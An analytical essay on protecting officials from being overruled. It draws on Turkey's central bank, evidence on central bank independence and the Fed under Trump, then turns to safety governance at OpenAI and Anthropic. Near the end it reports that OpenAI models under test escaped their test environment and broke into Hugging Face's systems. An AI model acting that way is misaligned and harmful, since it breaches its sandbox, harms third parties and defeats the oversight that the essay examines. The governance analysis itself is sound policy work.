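An official's protection depends on the easiest way to overrule them. Suppose a company requires a written, published order before its chief executive can reverse a safety decision. If the chief executive can also dismiss the officer without explanation, or cut the officer's budget, the requirement adds almost no protection. Turkey's president, for example, overruled his central bank by replacing its governors. The company would have to apply the same disclosure rule to dismissals, reassignments and budget cuts that follow a disagreement.

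The Australian procedure is probably the best one to copy. The officer would write down the objection, the leaders would write down their reasons and accept responsibility, and both documents would go to someone outside the leadership. The documents should go out before the release, however, because a company can't always take back a model, especially once outsiders have copies. Australia's Parliament may learn of an order weeks after it takes effect, which is tolerable because the bank can reverse a rate change later.

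New Zealand's approach could also help. Leaders who want to release a model over the officer's objection can usually dispute the evidence, and few outsiders can judge that dispute. Under a similar rule, leaders could overrule the officer only by openly raising the level of risk the company accepts, for every model and for a limited period. They would then have to defend a decision that is much easier to understand.

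But disclosure is a weaker restraint on a company than on a government. Investors may welcome the news that leaders overruled a cautious officer, in which case publicity would not deter the leaders. The gain from overruling also grows with the company's ambitions, as it does with k in the example, so a penalty that restrained a company when it was small may not restrain it once billions of dollars depend on a release. Wood (2006), in *Independent Central Banks*, argues that central banks are independent of governments when governments do not depend on them. Similarly, a developer that can afford to wait is less likely to overrule its safety officer than one that urgently needs the revenue.

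Finally, overruling the officer need not be equally hard in both directions. Leaders should be able to hold back a model that the officer has approved without much difficulty, because if that turns out to be a mistake, they can usually correct it later. The harder procedure should apply when they want to release a model that the officer has refused.

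## What happened to Turkey's central bank in 2018?

At the start of 2018, Turkish law protected the central bank's governor fairly well. The cabinet appointed the governor for five years and chose the deputies on the governor's recommendation, according to the Central Bank of the Republic of Turkey. Resmî Gazete's *Türkiye Cumhuriyet Merkez Bankası Kanunu* (1970), the central bank law, makes the bank solely responsible for carrying out monetary policy, though the bank sets the inflation target with the government. Article 28 allows the governor's removal only for breaking a ban on outside jobs, trading and shareholding, or for becoming permanently unable to do the work.

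In 2018, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gained control of Turkey's central bank by changing who appoints its governor and for how long. He did not repeal Article 28 or publish any order on interest rates. A year later, he dismissed a governor who had refused to cut rates.

### From London to the June election

Erdoğan visited London in mid-May 2018, about six weeks before an election that would turn Turkey's largely ceremonial presidency into an executive one. In an interview there, he told Bloomberg that "interest rates are the cause and inflation is the result" (Al-Monitor, *Turkey goes on risky quest to cut interest rates*, 2019). Nearly all economists believe that higher rates lower inflation, partly by supporting the currency. Erdoğan called the central bank independent but added that it could not ignore the president's signals.

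Gulf Times' *Erdogan intends to tighten grip on economy rate policy* reports his argument that voters blame the president when monetary policy causes hardship, so the president should have a say in it. That is a fair point about goals, but his government already had a say in the inflation target. It could have proposed a target above the existing 5% and defended it to voters. Erdogan wanted influence over the interest rate itself, which instrument independence leaves to the central bank.

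Erdoğan's theory of inflation also makes Turkey an odd example of time inconsistency. The leader in Rogoff's model knows that surprise inflation does harm and is tempted anyway. Erdoğan maintained that cheaper loans would both raise growth and lower inflation, so he saw no tradeoff. He probably felt the ordinary temptation too, since he plainly wanted growth. But it takes a larger penalty to restrain a leader who sees no downside to overruling an official. Leaders at an AI developer who sincerely believe a model is safe would be hard to restrain for the same reason.

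The lira fell about 2% to a record low on 15 May, leaving it more than 14% down since January, according to bne IntelliNews' *Turkish lira hammered again after Erdogan ‘unchained’ stakes claim to monetary role* (2018). The bank responded by raising its main rate from 13.5% to 16.5% at an emergency meeting on 23 May, and then to 17.75% on 7 June. The June rise of 1.25 points exceeded the 0.5 to 0.75 points economists had expected, as Ucer (2018) pointed out in *MPC disappoints, keeps rates unchanged*. It came less than three weeks before the election, even though the president publicly opposed high rates.

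### The July decrees

Erdoğan won the election on 24 June and took the oath on 9 July. Shortly before the ceremony, the government published Decree-Law 703, which removed the clause under which the cabinet appointed the governor for a five-year term. Free Malaysia Today's *Turkey removes clause on five-year term for central bank governor* (2018) reported that the decree-law also dropped a rule requiring deputy governors to have ten years' experience. The decree-law didn't specify who would appoint the next governor.

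A presidential decree on 10 July gave Erdoğan the power to appoint the governor, the deputies and the members of the committee that sets interest rates, all for four years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *President to appoint central bank governor for 4 year period*. He had also put his son-in-law, Berat Albayrak, in charge of a merged treasury and finance ministry, and dropped Mehmet Şimşek, the minister investors trusted most. The lira fell about 3% overnight on news of the cabinet, then recovered most of the loss.

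MNI, a market news service, told traders that under the decree governors could not be removed before their terms ended. This mattered a great deal, because a president who can appoint but not dismiss has to wait for a vacancy. However, the decree, Turkish Presidency's *Üst Kademe Kamu Yöneticileri ile Kamu Kurum ve Kuruluşlarında Atama Usûllerine Dair* (2018), contains no such statement. The protection has to be pieced together from two articles and two lists:

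- Article 4 lets the president remove the officials on list I before their terms end, and the governor is on list I.
- Article 7 exempts the officials on list III from Article 4, and the governor is on list III too, with a term of four years.

The natural reading is that the exemption takes precedence, so this decree gave the president no power to dismiss a governor early. MNI reported a reasonable inference as if it were the decree's wording. But a protection that rests on inference is easier to argue away than an explicit one, and two other articles made that easier still. Article 12 overrides conflicting rules in other legislation on any matter the decree covers. Article 13 authorises the president to resolve doubts about how the decree applies, including doubts about the governor's protection.

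### The decision to hold rates

The rate-setting committee met on 24 July for the first time since the decrees. Annual inflation had reached 15.39% in June, about three times the target. Most analysts expected the committee to raise its interest rate by at least one percentage point, but it left the rate at 17.75%. The lira fell as much as 4.2% that day, according to The National's *Turkey shock interest hold sees lira plummet as banks suffer*, and reached 4.94 to the dollar.

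The Central Bank of the Republic of Turkey gave its reasons in *Press Release on Interest Rates (2018-27)* (2018). It said that demand within Turkey was slowing and that the recent inflation came mainly from higher costs and volatile food prices. The committee would also watch the delayed effects of its earlier rate rises, and it promised further rises if necessary. This reasoning was not absurd, because the bank had added five points in the second quarter and rate rises take months to have their full effect. Raising rates in response to a temporary jump in food prices can also do real damage for little benefit.

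The minutes make the decision harder to defend. According to the Central Bank of the Republic of Turkey's *Press Release on Summary of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting (2018-29)* (2018), the committee raised its forecast of inflation at the end of 2018 by five percentage points, to 13.4%. It found that price rises had spread well beyond food and judged that inflation was more likely to exceed the forecast than to fall short of it.

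Comparing the bank's rate with the latest inflation figure shows what the hold meant in practice.

| Date in 2018 | Bank's main rate | Latest annual inflation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | 13.5% | 10.9% | 2.6 points |
| 7 June | 17.75% | 12.15% | 5.6 points |
| 24 July | 17.75% | 15.39% | 2.4 points |
| 13 September | 24% | 17.90% | 6.1 points |

Between June and July, the bank held its rate while rising inflation closed more than half of the gap between the two. By this measure, policy was slightly looser on 24 July than before the emergency rise in May. In the bank's defence, borrowers care more about future inflation than past inflation, and the bank expected inflation to be 9.3% by the end of 2019. If people had believed that forecast, 17.75% would have been a very high rate. But the bank's April forecast had just turned out to be wrong by five points, so people had little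 reason to rely on this one.

Analysts concluded that the government had pressured the bank. Jason Tuvey of the consultancy Capital Economics told the Associated Press (2018) that Erdoğan was "already using his strengthened position to influence monetary policy". Nobody produced an instruction, so the evidence was circumstantial and consisted mostly of timing. The committee exceeded expectations in June but fell short of them in July, and the election, the decrees and Albayrak's appointment came between the two decisions.

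There may have been no instruction, though. Governor Murat Çetinkaya knew that the president would now choose his successor and his deputies, and he may have decided not to provoke him, like the threatened official in Lohmann's model. The committee may also have been waiting for the economic plan Albayrak had promised, and the minutes mention closer coordination with the government. An independent bank can reasonably wait to see a budget, but waiting is much less reasonable when the finance minister is the president's son-in-law and inflation has risen three points in a month.

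Political pressure probably explains much of the bank's decision not to raise interest rates. The bank seems more likely to have anticipated what the government wanted than to have received an order. Its stated reasons could justify a smaller rise than investors wanted, but they don't easily justify no rise at all.

### The August crisis and the September rise

On 10 August the United States doubled its tariffs on Turkish steel and aluminium, in a dispute over an American pastor whom Turkey had detained. The lira collapsed, and by 13 August a dollar cost about 7.2 lira. Many Turkish companies had borrowed in dollars and euros, and the country's foreign-currency liabilities, net of offshore assets, had reached a record $221 billion in April. A company with a $1 million debt owed the equivalent of about 4.6 million lira in early July and 7.2 million at the lira's lowest point in August, but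 its lira income had not risen.

The order of events helps to separate these causes. The lira lost nearly 30% of its value in 2018, and had already lost 22% by 24 July, according to Quartz. Most of the year's net loss therefore came before the tariffs. The lira also fell sharply on several days when the main news was about control of the bank, including 15 May, 9 July and 24 July. On 11 July it hit another record low after Erdoğan predicted lower rates, according to bne IntelliNews' *Markets rattled as Turkish central bank opts to not hike rates* (2018).

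These daily falls show that investors cared about political control, but adding them up would not give its total effect, because the lira partly recovered from some of them and investors had presumably expected some of the news already. Argentina's peso also fell that year, by even more than the lira. The tariffs probably explain why the crisis came in August and why the lira fell so steeply, and the foreign debt explains why the fall hurt so much, but neither explains why the bank did not raise interest rates in July.

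The bank first tightened indirectly. InvestMacro's *Turkey raises rate 675 bps, to tighten further if needed* described how it stopped lending to commercial banks at its main rate and lent to them through its overnight facility instead. The overnight rate was 19.25%, so banks paid 1.5 points more while the main rate stayed at 17.75%. The bank could do this quickly in a crisis, and without an announcement that the president would have disliked.

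On 13 September the committee raised the main rate by 6.25 points, to 24%. The median forecast among economists was a rise of 4.25 points, according to Alaturka. Erdoğan had called for lower rates that same day. Çetinkaya was still governor, and five of the six people at the meeting had also taken part in the July decision.

In September the committee raised rates by more than economists expected, even though the decrees were in force and Erdoğan's opposition was public. This rules out the simplest account, that he took command of interest rates in July and the committee then did as he wished. But it doesn't show that the bank was free in July. Turkey's bank did roughly the reverse of what Lohmann's model predicts, giving way when the danger looked manageable and acting once there was a crisis.

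The most likely reason is that the crisis gave the president much more to lose by forcing the bank to hold rates again. The lira was collapsing, and low rates threatened to bankrupt companies that owed dollars. Currency traders penalized interference with the bank when the law did not, though this protected the bank only as long as the emergency lasted. Traders could do this because the lira's price moves within minutes of a bad decision, and nothing comparable exists for AI safety.

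### The dismissal of Murat Çetinkaya

Erdoğan removed Çetinkaya on 6 July 2019 and promoted a deputy governor, Murat Uysal, to replace him. The decree gave no reason, according to Arab News' *Turkey sacks central bank governor* (2019). Newspapers reported that Çetinkaya's term would have ended in 2020. He had taken office in April 2016, when the law set a five-year term, so the new four-year limit had apparently shortened his term.

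According to Bianet, a Turkish news site, the decree cited Article 2 of the July 2018 presidential decree, which covers appointments, and Additional Article 35 of Decree-Law 375, a general text on public officials. *When Erdoğan decides, law is null and void* (2019), an article from a Turkish free-speech group, explains that Additional Article 35 let the president remove senior officials for missing "institutional targets". Business Recorder later reported that the president's power to fire governors dated from a 2018 decree-law.

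Traders who took comfort from the presidential decree in July 2018 were mistaken, because Erdoğan could use another provision instead.

Durmuş Yılmaz, a former governor, objected that a governor who doesn't resign can be removed only on the grounds in the central bank law. The columnist Uğur Gürses added that a presidential decree is not above the law. A defender of the dismissal could answer that Decree-Law 375 had the force of a statute, which would make this a conflict between two laws of equal rank. Even then, the critics seem to have the better case, because lawyers normally prefer a rule written for a particular office to a general rule about officials. The argument didn't help Çetinkaya, who had already left the bank and been replaced.

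Erdoğan told his party's lawmakers that he had sacked Çetinkaya for refusing repeated demands to cut interest rates, according to Reuters' *Erdogan says Turkish central bank chief ousted for refusing rate cuts*, which cited the newspaper Hürriyet.

That motive seems inconsistent with the legal ground. If the governor had missed a target, it was because inflation was too high, and the usual remedy would be a higher rate. On Erdoğan's theory, however, high rates had caused the inflation, so the governor had missed the target by refusing to cut them. A spokesman for the main opposition party asked whether Çetinkaya alone was responsible for inflation, in Hürriyet Daily News' *CHP slams the removal of central bank chief*. Under this rule the president decided that, and a numerical target gives an official little protection if their superior decides why they missed it.

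At Uysal's first meeting, on 25 July 2019, the committee cut the rate from 24% to 19.75%. Inflation had fallen from a peak of 25%, and analysts expected a small cut, so only the size of the cut suggests political influence. Two weeks later the bank removed more than ten senior officials, including its chief economist, as Central Banking's *Erdoğan sidelines senior central bank officials* reported.

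### Five governors in five years

Uysal remained governor until November 2020. His successor, Naci Ağbal, raised rates, and Erdoğan fired him in March 2021 after four months in office, just over a day after a rise of two percentage points. Erdoğan relied on the same two legal provisions as in 2019. Central Banking's *Turkish president fires third central bank governor in a row* reported another sharp fall in the lira. In October 2021 Erdoğan dismissed three more rate-setters, Semih Tümen, Uğur Namık Küçük and Abdullah Yavaş, according to Duvar English's *Erdoğan fires three Central Bank policymakers in midnight decree* (2021). Küçük and Yavaş had both taken part in the September 2018 decision to raise rates.

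Under the next governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, the bank cut its rate from 19% to 14% between September and December 2021, and eventually to 8.5%. Annual inflation peaked at about 85% in October 2022. The war in Ukraine can account for only a modest part of that, because it had raised energy and food prices everywhere, yet inflation in the euro area reached only 10.6% that month. The rate cuts and the fall in the lira that followed them are much more likely to explain the rest.

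Erdoğan reversed course after winning re-election in May 2023. He brought Şimşek back as finance minister and appointed Hafize Gaye Erkan as governor, and by March 2024 the bank had raised its rate from 8.5% to 50%. Erkan had already left in February 2024 amid controversy over her family's unofficial role at the bank, and Erdoğan's decree again cited Additional Article 35, according to YetkinReport's *Turkish Central Bank Governor Erkan “removed from office”* (2024). Under her successor, Fatih Karahan, the bank began to lower the rate at the end of 2024. In December 2025 the rate was 38% and inflation was still about 31%.

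The bank made these very large rises even though its governor had no more legal protection than Çetinkaya had. It could do so because the president had changed his mind, or at least had decided to tolerate high rates. A weakly protected official can follow a strict policy for as long as their superior wants one. Judged by its interest rate alone, the bank would have seemed much more independent in 2024, even though Erdoğan had just removed his fifth governor in five years.

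The main opposition party challenged Decree-Law 703 in 2018, but the Turkish Constitutional Court did not decide the case until December 2023. Its ruling, published in June 2024, struck down the power to dismiss governors early but gave parliament twelve months to legislate. The court objected mainly to how the government had made the rules. Its *Press Release concerning the Decision Annulling Certain Provisions of Decree-Law no. 703* (2024) explains that many provisions went beyond what parliament had authorised the government to change by decree. The justice minister insisted that the president's powers were unaffected, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top court's ruling won't affect presidential powers, says minister*.

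Parliament amended Decree-Law 375 in a law published in the official gazette, Resmî Gazete, on 30 May 2025, days before the deadline. In July 2026, Article 28 of the central bank law still limited removal to the two grounds it listed when Erdoğan dismissed Çetinkaya. The paragraph that once guaranteed the governor a five-year term had not been restored.

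## Do legal protections keep central banks independent in practice?

Turkey's governor lost his job while the law protecting him was still in force, but one case isn't enough to tell how often this happens. Since the early 1990s, economists have compared central bank laws with inflation across many countries, and they generally find that legal protection lowers inflation. The effect varies a lot between countries and seems to depend on whether anyone will defend the law when a government ignores it.

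### Laws, governors and inflation

*Central bank independence* (2026), a speech by Nagel, the president of Germany's Bundesbank, reviews this research. Nagel is not a neutral judge of the subject, but he presents the critics' arguments fairly.

Alesina and Summers (1993) scored the central banks of sixteen OECD countries, most of them rich, on whether the government could interfere with the bank's aims and whether the bank could use its tools freely. Countries whose banks scored higher had lower and steadier inflation, and their growth was no weaker or less stable. Between 1955 and 1988, prices rose about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, whose banks scored highest, and about 8% a year in New Zealand and Spain, whose banks scored lowest. But the sample is small, and the countries differ in many ways besides their central bank laws.

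Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) added developing countries, for up to 72 countries in all, and coded the laws in more detail. Their index covered the governor's term and dismissal, the bank's objectives, who sets policy, and how much the bank may lend to the government. A higher score again went with lower inflation in rich countries, but not in developing countries. There, how often the governor changed predicted inflation. A bank with eight governors in twenty years has a turnover rate of 0.4 a year. Its governors last two and a half years on average, so almost any new political leader can soon install a new one.

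A central bank probably needs independence in practice as well as in law, but turnover among its governors is an imperfect measure of independence in practice. Governments may replace governors because inflation is high, in which case the inflation causes the turnover. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) studied governors in 137 countries and found that high inflation and political instability both make a governor's replacement more likely. Low turnover can also mislead, since a governor who always obliges the government may stay for decades.

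Governments also pressure governors they leave in place. Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) searched analysts' country reports for signs of such pressure at 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. In an average year, about one bank in ten came under pressure, nearly always to loosen policy, and pressure was associated with higher inflation. The true share is probably larger, because such reports miss private conversations and banks that gave way before anyone asked, as in Lohmann's model.

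In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel tried to measure private pressure by using archives to count presidents' personal contacts with Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. To separate pressure from ordinary business, he relied on Richard Nixon's well-documented demands for easier money from the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, before the 1972 election. He estimates that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's eventually raises American prices by about 7 or 8%, with no clear gain in output. The estimate depends heavily on one episode in a decade that also had two oil shocks, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Still, Burns had much the same legal protection as later chairs, and Nixon got his way without dismissing him.

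A government can also avoid having to pressure a central bank by choosing a leader who shares its views. Bodea (2025), in *Trump's push to fire Fed governor threatens central bank independence*, cites a finding that the head of government, alone or with other members of the executive, appoints about 70% of central bank leaders. Nagel reports that Ioannidou and colleagues found that legal protections have grown stronger in many countries since 1980 while appointments have become more political, and that political appointments weaken the link between these protections and inflation.

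### Posen's objection

Adam Posen, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued in the mid-1990s that something other than the law might explain the pattern in all these comparisons. Banks and investors usually dislike high inflation, and where they have enough influence they can secure both an independent central bank and low inflation. The two would then occur together even if the law had no effect on inflation. A country that copied the law without an influential lobby against inflation would gain little from it.

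Nagel collects several economists' responses to Posen. Crowe and Meade (2008) tried to isolate statistically the differences in independence that inflation itself can't explain, and still found that countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Brumm (2011) found that independence and inflation affect each other, but that greater independence was still linked to lower inflation after accounting for this. Agur (2021) found that in advanced economies legal reform came before the fall in inflation, with no sign of the reverse.

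The timing evidence doesn't fully answer Posen. A coalition that opposes inflation could win power, pass a central bank law and then bring inflation down. The law would come first even if it contributed nothing to the fall in inflation. The estimated effect also tends to shrink once researchers correct for such problems. Klomp and de Haan (2010) found a significant effect in only a minority of more than 100 countries. Of two later studies that separated rich countries from developing ones, one found an effect only in the developing countries and the other only in the rich ones. Such laws probably have some effect of their own, but nobody can say with much confidence how large it is or where to expect it.

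The strength of the rule of law helps to explain the variation. Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks write in Good Authority's *Can central banks and sound money survive a collapse* (2025) that legal independence has its clearest effect where the rule of law is strong. There, a government has to build a new consensus before it can change the bank's law, and its opponents can fight the change in court and in the press. EconoFact compared 150 countries from 2000 to 2023 and found lower inflation in those with more effective governments, even after allowing for differences in central bank law. However, its measure of effectiveness is based on people's perceptions, and people may well think less of a government because prices are soaring. The individual cases are more persuasive. Turkey and Argentina both scored higher than New Zealand on the usual measures of central bank law but had much worse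 inflation. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995 and later had hyperinflation.

Legal protection can help without good courts. Bodea notes that even in authoritarian countries, it has helped to reduce inflation and limit central bank lending to the government. A statute discourages interference a little almost anywhere, if only because breaking it is embarrassing.

But the replies to Posen don't refute one implication of his argument. Even if a law lowers inflation by itself, it needs people to defend it, so insulation lasts where someone powerful wants it to last. The law still helps those people, because they can point to a fixed term and bring a case in court. Where nobody cares enough, governments can weaken a bank without changing the rules for dismissing its governor. By Bodea's count, at least 23 countries have added to their central bank's goals since 2000, and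 almost 40 have loosened the limits on lending to the government over the past two decades.

### The Federal Reserve since 2025

Formal protection should be most likely to work in the United States, which has a strong legal system and where the Fed has powerful supporters in Congress and in finance. However, the Fed's legal protection is weaker than its reputation suggests. Bodea and Hicks point out that the chair serves only four years and that the law explicitly protects governors, but not the chair, from dismissal.

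President Trump wanted lower interest rates, and his administration put pressure on the Fed in three main places.

The first was the chair, Jerome Powell. In January 2026 news broke that the Justice Department was investigating whether Powell had lied to a Senate committee about the Fed's $2.4 billion building renovation. Powell, who had largely ignored the president's attacks until then, said publicly that the issue was whether "political pressure or intimidation" would direct monetary policy. A judge threw out the subpoenas, and prosecutors dropped the case in April. The Fed's inspector general, whom Powell had asked to review the project, reported in September that the Fed had managed it badly but found no reason to suspect a crime, according to Rugaber's *Fed watchdog finds no crimes in $2.4B building renovation, only mismanagement* (2026). The prosecutor's office said it was reviewing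 the report.

The investigation seems to have backfired, because the president lost a vacancy on the board that he could have expected to fill. Chairs usually leave the board when they hand over the job, but Powell stayed on as a governor when his term as chair ended in May. He said he would remain at least until he was convinced that the investigation was over, and his term as governor runs until January 2028.

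The second target was Lisa Cook, the governor whom Trump tried to dismiss in August 2025. No president had tried to remove a Fed governor before. Two lower courts blocked the dismissal, and the Supreme Court then let her stay without deciding whether the false statements she allegedly made before joining the Fed would count as cause for removal. In August 2026 the White House demanded that she respond to the allegations, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026).

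The committee that Trump set up in October will recommend whether there is cause to dismiss Cook. ABC News lists its members as Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, Andrea Lucas, whom Trump appointed to lead another agency, and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. On November 3 the committee warned Cook that it might hold her absence against her. Three days later both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). In a letter released on November 17, her lawyers refused a December hearing and called the panel a façade for a decision already made. At that point she was still a governor, and what counts as cause was still unsettled.

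Trump also chose Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, but that was not enough to control the Fed or bring rates down. The Fed raised rates on September 16, for the first time in more than three years, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026). It then declined to cut them on October 28, days before the midterm elections, as Ewall-Wice reported in *Trump Suffers Blow as Fed Blows Off Interest Rate Cut* (2026).

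This is good but limited evidence that the Fed still sets its own policy. Inflation was high and a war with Iran was making it worse, so even a compliant chair might have found a cut hard to justify. The president also backed Warsh, his own appointee, the day after the rise rather than fight him, according to Ruberry's *Trump backs Fed's Warsh following rate hike* (2026). The Associated Press reported that Trump and some of his advisers instead blamed the rest of the rate-setting committee for forcing the rise. Sharing the decision with a committee can let a chair disappoint the president who appointed him without appearing to defy him alone.

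### Which protections made a difference

Court orders mattered most in keeping Cook in office. Without them, she would have been out since August 2025, whatever judges eventually decided about her case. Unlike Turkey's governor, she could keep working while her removal was disputed. But the Supreme Court decided by a single vote. The wording of the statute can't explain the result by itself, because the same court refused to enforce similar protection for members of other agencies. It made an exception for the Fed, which a later court could narrow.

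The Fed's structure also helped. The seven governors' staggered terms produce one scheduled vacancy every two years, so a president can count on only two in a four-year term. Interest rates are set by a larger committee of twelve voting members, made up of the governors and five presidents of regional Reserve Banks, whom regional boards choose. A majority takes seven votes, so a president relying on governors alone would need all of them. But the Reserve Bank presidents also need the approval of the board of governors, where four votes are a majority, which makes even a single seat like Cook's or Powell's worth fighting over at length.

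The effect of markets is harder to assess. Nagel describes a study in which two Bundesbank economists, Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, measured how market prices moved around Trump's social media posts and press reports about the Fed. When pressure on the Fed rose, share prices fell, gold rose and the dollar weakened. The fall in share prices is a real penalty for a president who cares about the stock market. But yields on government debt also fell, which makes government borrowing cheaper, and Trump has partly defended his demand for lower rates on budgetary grounds. Expectations of inflation didn't rise either. The market reaction therefore gave Trump some of what he wanted, and the attacks continued.

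Congress did less to support the Fed than its reputation would suggest. Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Fed, called its response limited and "troubling", and thought many Republicans were reluctant to challenge the president directly. Some leading Republicans did object to the Powell investigation. Congress probably helped mainly by leaving the law governing the Fed unchanged. This was important because Congress could remove most of the Fed's protections by ordinary legislation.

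Paul Fisher, a former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, is more pessimistic about such contests. He writes in Warwick Business School's *War of independence* that in a direct confrontation with the government "there can be only one winner", because whoever delegates a power can take it back. This is an experienced official's judgement rather than a count of cases. The Fed's record since 2025 doesn't refute it, because the president has acted largely alone, while judges have resisted him and legislators have mostly stood aside. A president and Congress acting together could almost certainly win. The Fed's protections therefore depend on power staying divided, and similar protections would be much weaker in an organisation with one undisputed leader.

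### Conditions to check in any organisation

These cases suggest some tests that an outsider could apply to any official who is supposed to be insulated:

- Someone outside the superior's control decides whether there are grounds for dismissal. The Cook case shows how much a clause like "for cause" is worth when the president's own appointees interpret it first.
- The official keeps the job, and the authority that goes with it, until that decision is final.
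- The superior can't change the outcome by replacing one person. It helps to count how many seats would have to change hands, and how soon they fall vacant.
- Somebody with real power loses something if the insulation fails, and has a way to act, such as a lawsuit or a vote on appointments.
- The official can disclose pressure without asking permission, as Powell did.
- At least one decision that the superior openly opposed has stood, and the people who made it were still in their jobs a year later.

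## Who can stop a model release at an AI developer, and how secure is that person?

At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt a model release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated staff member decide together, and in one special case they also need approval from the board and a group of outside trustees. These people have more power than advisers, but none of them is known to have anything like a Fed governor's protection against dismissal. The companies can also rewrite most of the rules these people work under.

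### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company that the Foundation controls. The Foundation holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. This structure dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised and the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in exchange for commitments. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded these commitments in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists most of the same ones.

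A release decision starts with employees. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework, a Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At this stage, the group only recommends, and the company's leaders decide.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit's board can stop a release that the company's leaders want. Paragraph 11 of the memorandum lets it require protective measures, including a halt, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so the leaders can't overcome an objection by showing that the model passed every test in the framework. Paragraph 9 also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If this right works as its name suggests, the company has to wait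 for the committee to agree before it acts.

Under paragraph 8, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. The rule addresses the conflict of interest that a developer's leaders face, but it would be hard to enforce because a director who wanted the revenue could sincerely argue that the mission depends on OpenAI's success.

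The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, held the job before the reorganisation and kept it. He may attend all the company's board meetings, and he receives the same regular information as its directors, plus any other safety information they get. This access doesn't help him if managers also keep a problem from the directors.

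Kolter's position is less secure than his powers suggest. The memorandum made him chair at the time of the reorganisation, but it sets no term for him or the other members and no grounds for removing them. The nonprofit's board presumably chooses the committee, as boards usually do, so it could replace him with any director who isn't on the company's board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would have a vote on that decision as a member of the nonprofit's board, but he couldn't dismiss Kolter alone, as Turkey's president could dismiss a central bank governor.

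The committee's authority is better protected than its members. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need permission, so a modest change could go ahead over the attorney general's objections. Abolishing the power to halt releases would be harder, because the memorandum includes a promise that the committee will keep it.

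The nonprofit's board could take a less direct route by giving up its special shares, which would end its control of the company. It would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

### Can the committee use its powers?

The most detailed assessment of the SSC comes from five critics of the reorganisation at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, who write together as Not For Private Gain (2026). In September they found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grantmaking. The committee's members are all part-time directors, and without their own staff they have to rely on the company's employees to tell them how dangerous a model is. A Fed governor, by contrast, can ask hundreds of economists who don't work for the president.

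These critics consider the reorganisation "a major loss for the public", but they rate OpenAI as compliant on the power to halt releases because Kolter testified in court that the committee had formally asked for delays twice. There could also be staff whom OpenAI has not announced.

Paragraph 13 of the memorandum obliges the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs, so the memorandum doesn't prevent the committee from having staff. If the two disagree about the amount, the nonprofit's board decides. This is a strong budget protection, comparable to the Fed's freedom from annual appropriations, but the board has to use it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the same court that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". A chair with that view seems unlikely to demand a large oversight staff.

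When the critics wrote, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including every other member of the SSC. Those committee members had to ignore revenue when judging a model's safety, while also helping to run a business that depended on revenue. In July OpenAI had added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). According to Not For Private Gain, both men run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

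The contract that contains the approval right is also unpublished, though OpenAI had to give California's attorney general a copy. Outsiders therefore can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". The scope of the right matters because a model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. A committee that could only block releases could not have stopped those tests. The memorandum refers to "model development and deployment", which supports reading the right as covering more than releases, but the contract presumably settles the question.

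### What has changed at OpenAI since the critics' report

OpenAI has since made an appointment that resembles the kind Rogoff advised. On 9 September it said that Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on keeping AI under human control, would join the nonprofit's board and the SSC. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) quotes him as writing that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI "to an acceptable level".

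Christiano is a conservative official in Rogoff's sense, and his record is long enough for outsiders to know his views. But he is one member of the committee and has no more tenure than the others.

Paragraph 14 also requires a second director, besides the SSC's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the reorganisation, by late October 2026. Christiano would meet this requirement as long as he stays off the company's board. The nonprofit would then have a second person eligible to chair the committee, which would help if Kolter left but would also make Kolter easier to replace.

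The Preparedness Framework has changed less than it should have. OpenAI last revised it in April 2025, before the reorganisation, and promised to review it at least once a year. According to Not For Private Gain, the text in September 2026 still omitted the SSC's power to halt a release. OpenAI also said it would update the framework before any model reached "critical", the highest danger level, for which the existing text specified no safeguards.

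According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August after a model called Astra came close to that level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach that level. The company released Astra within days.

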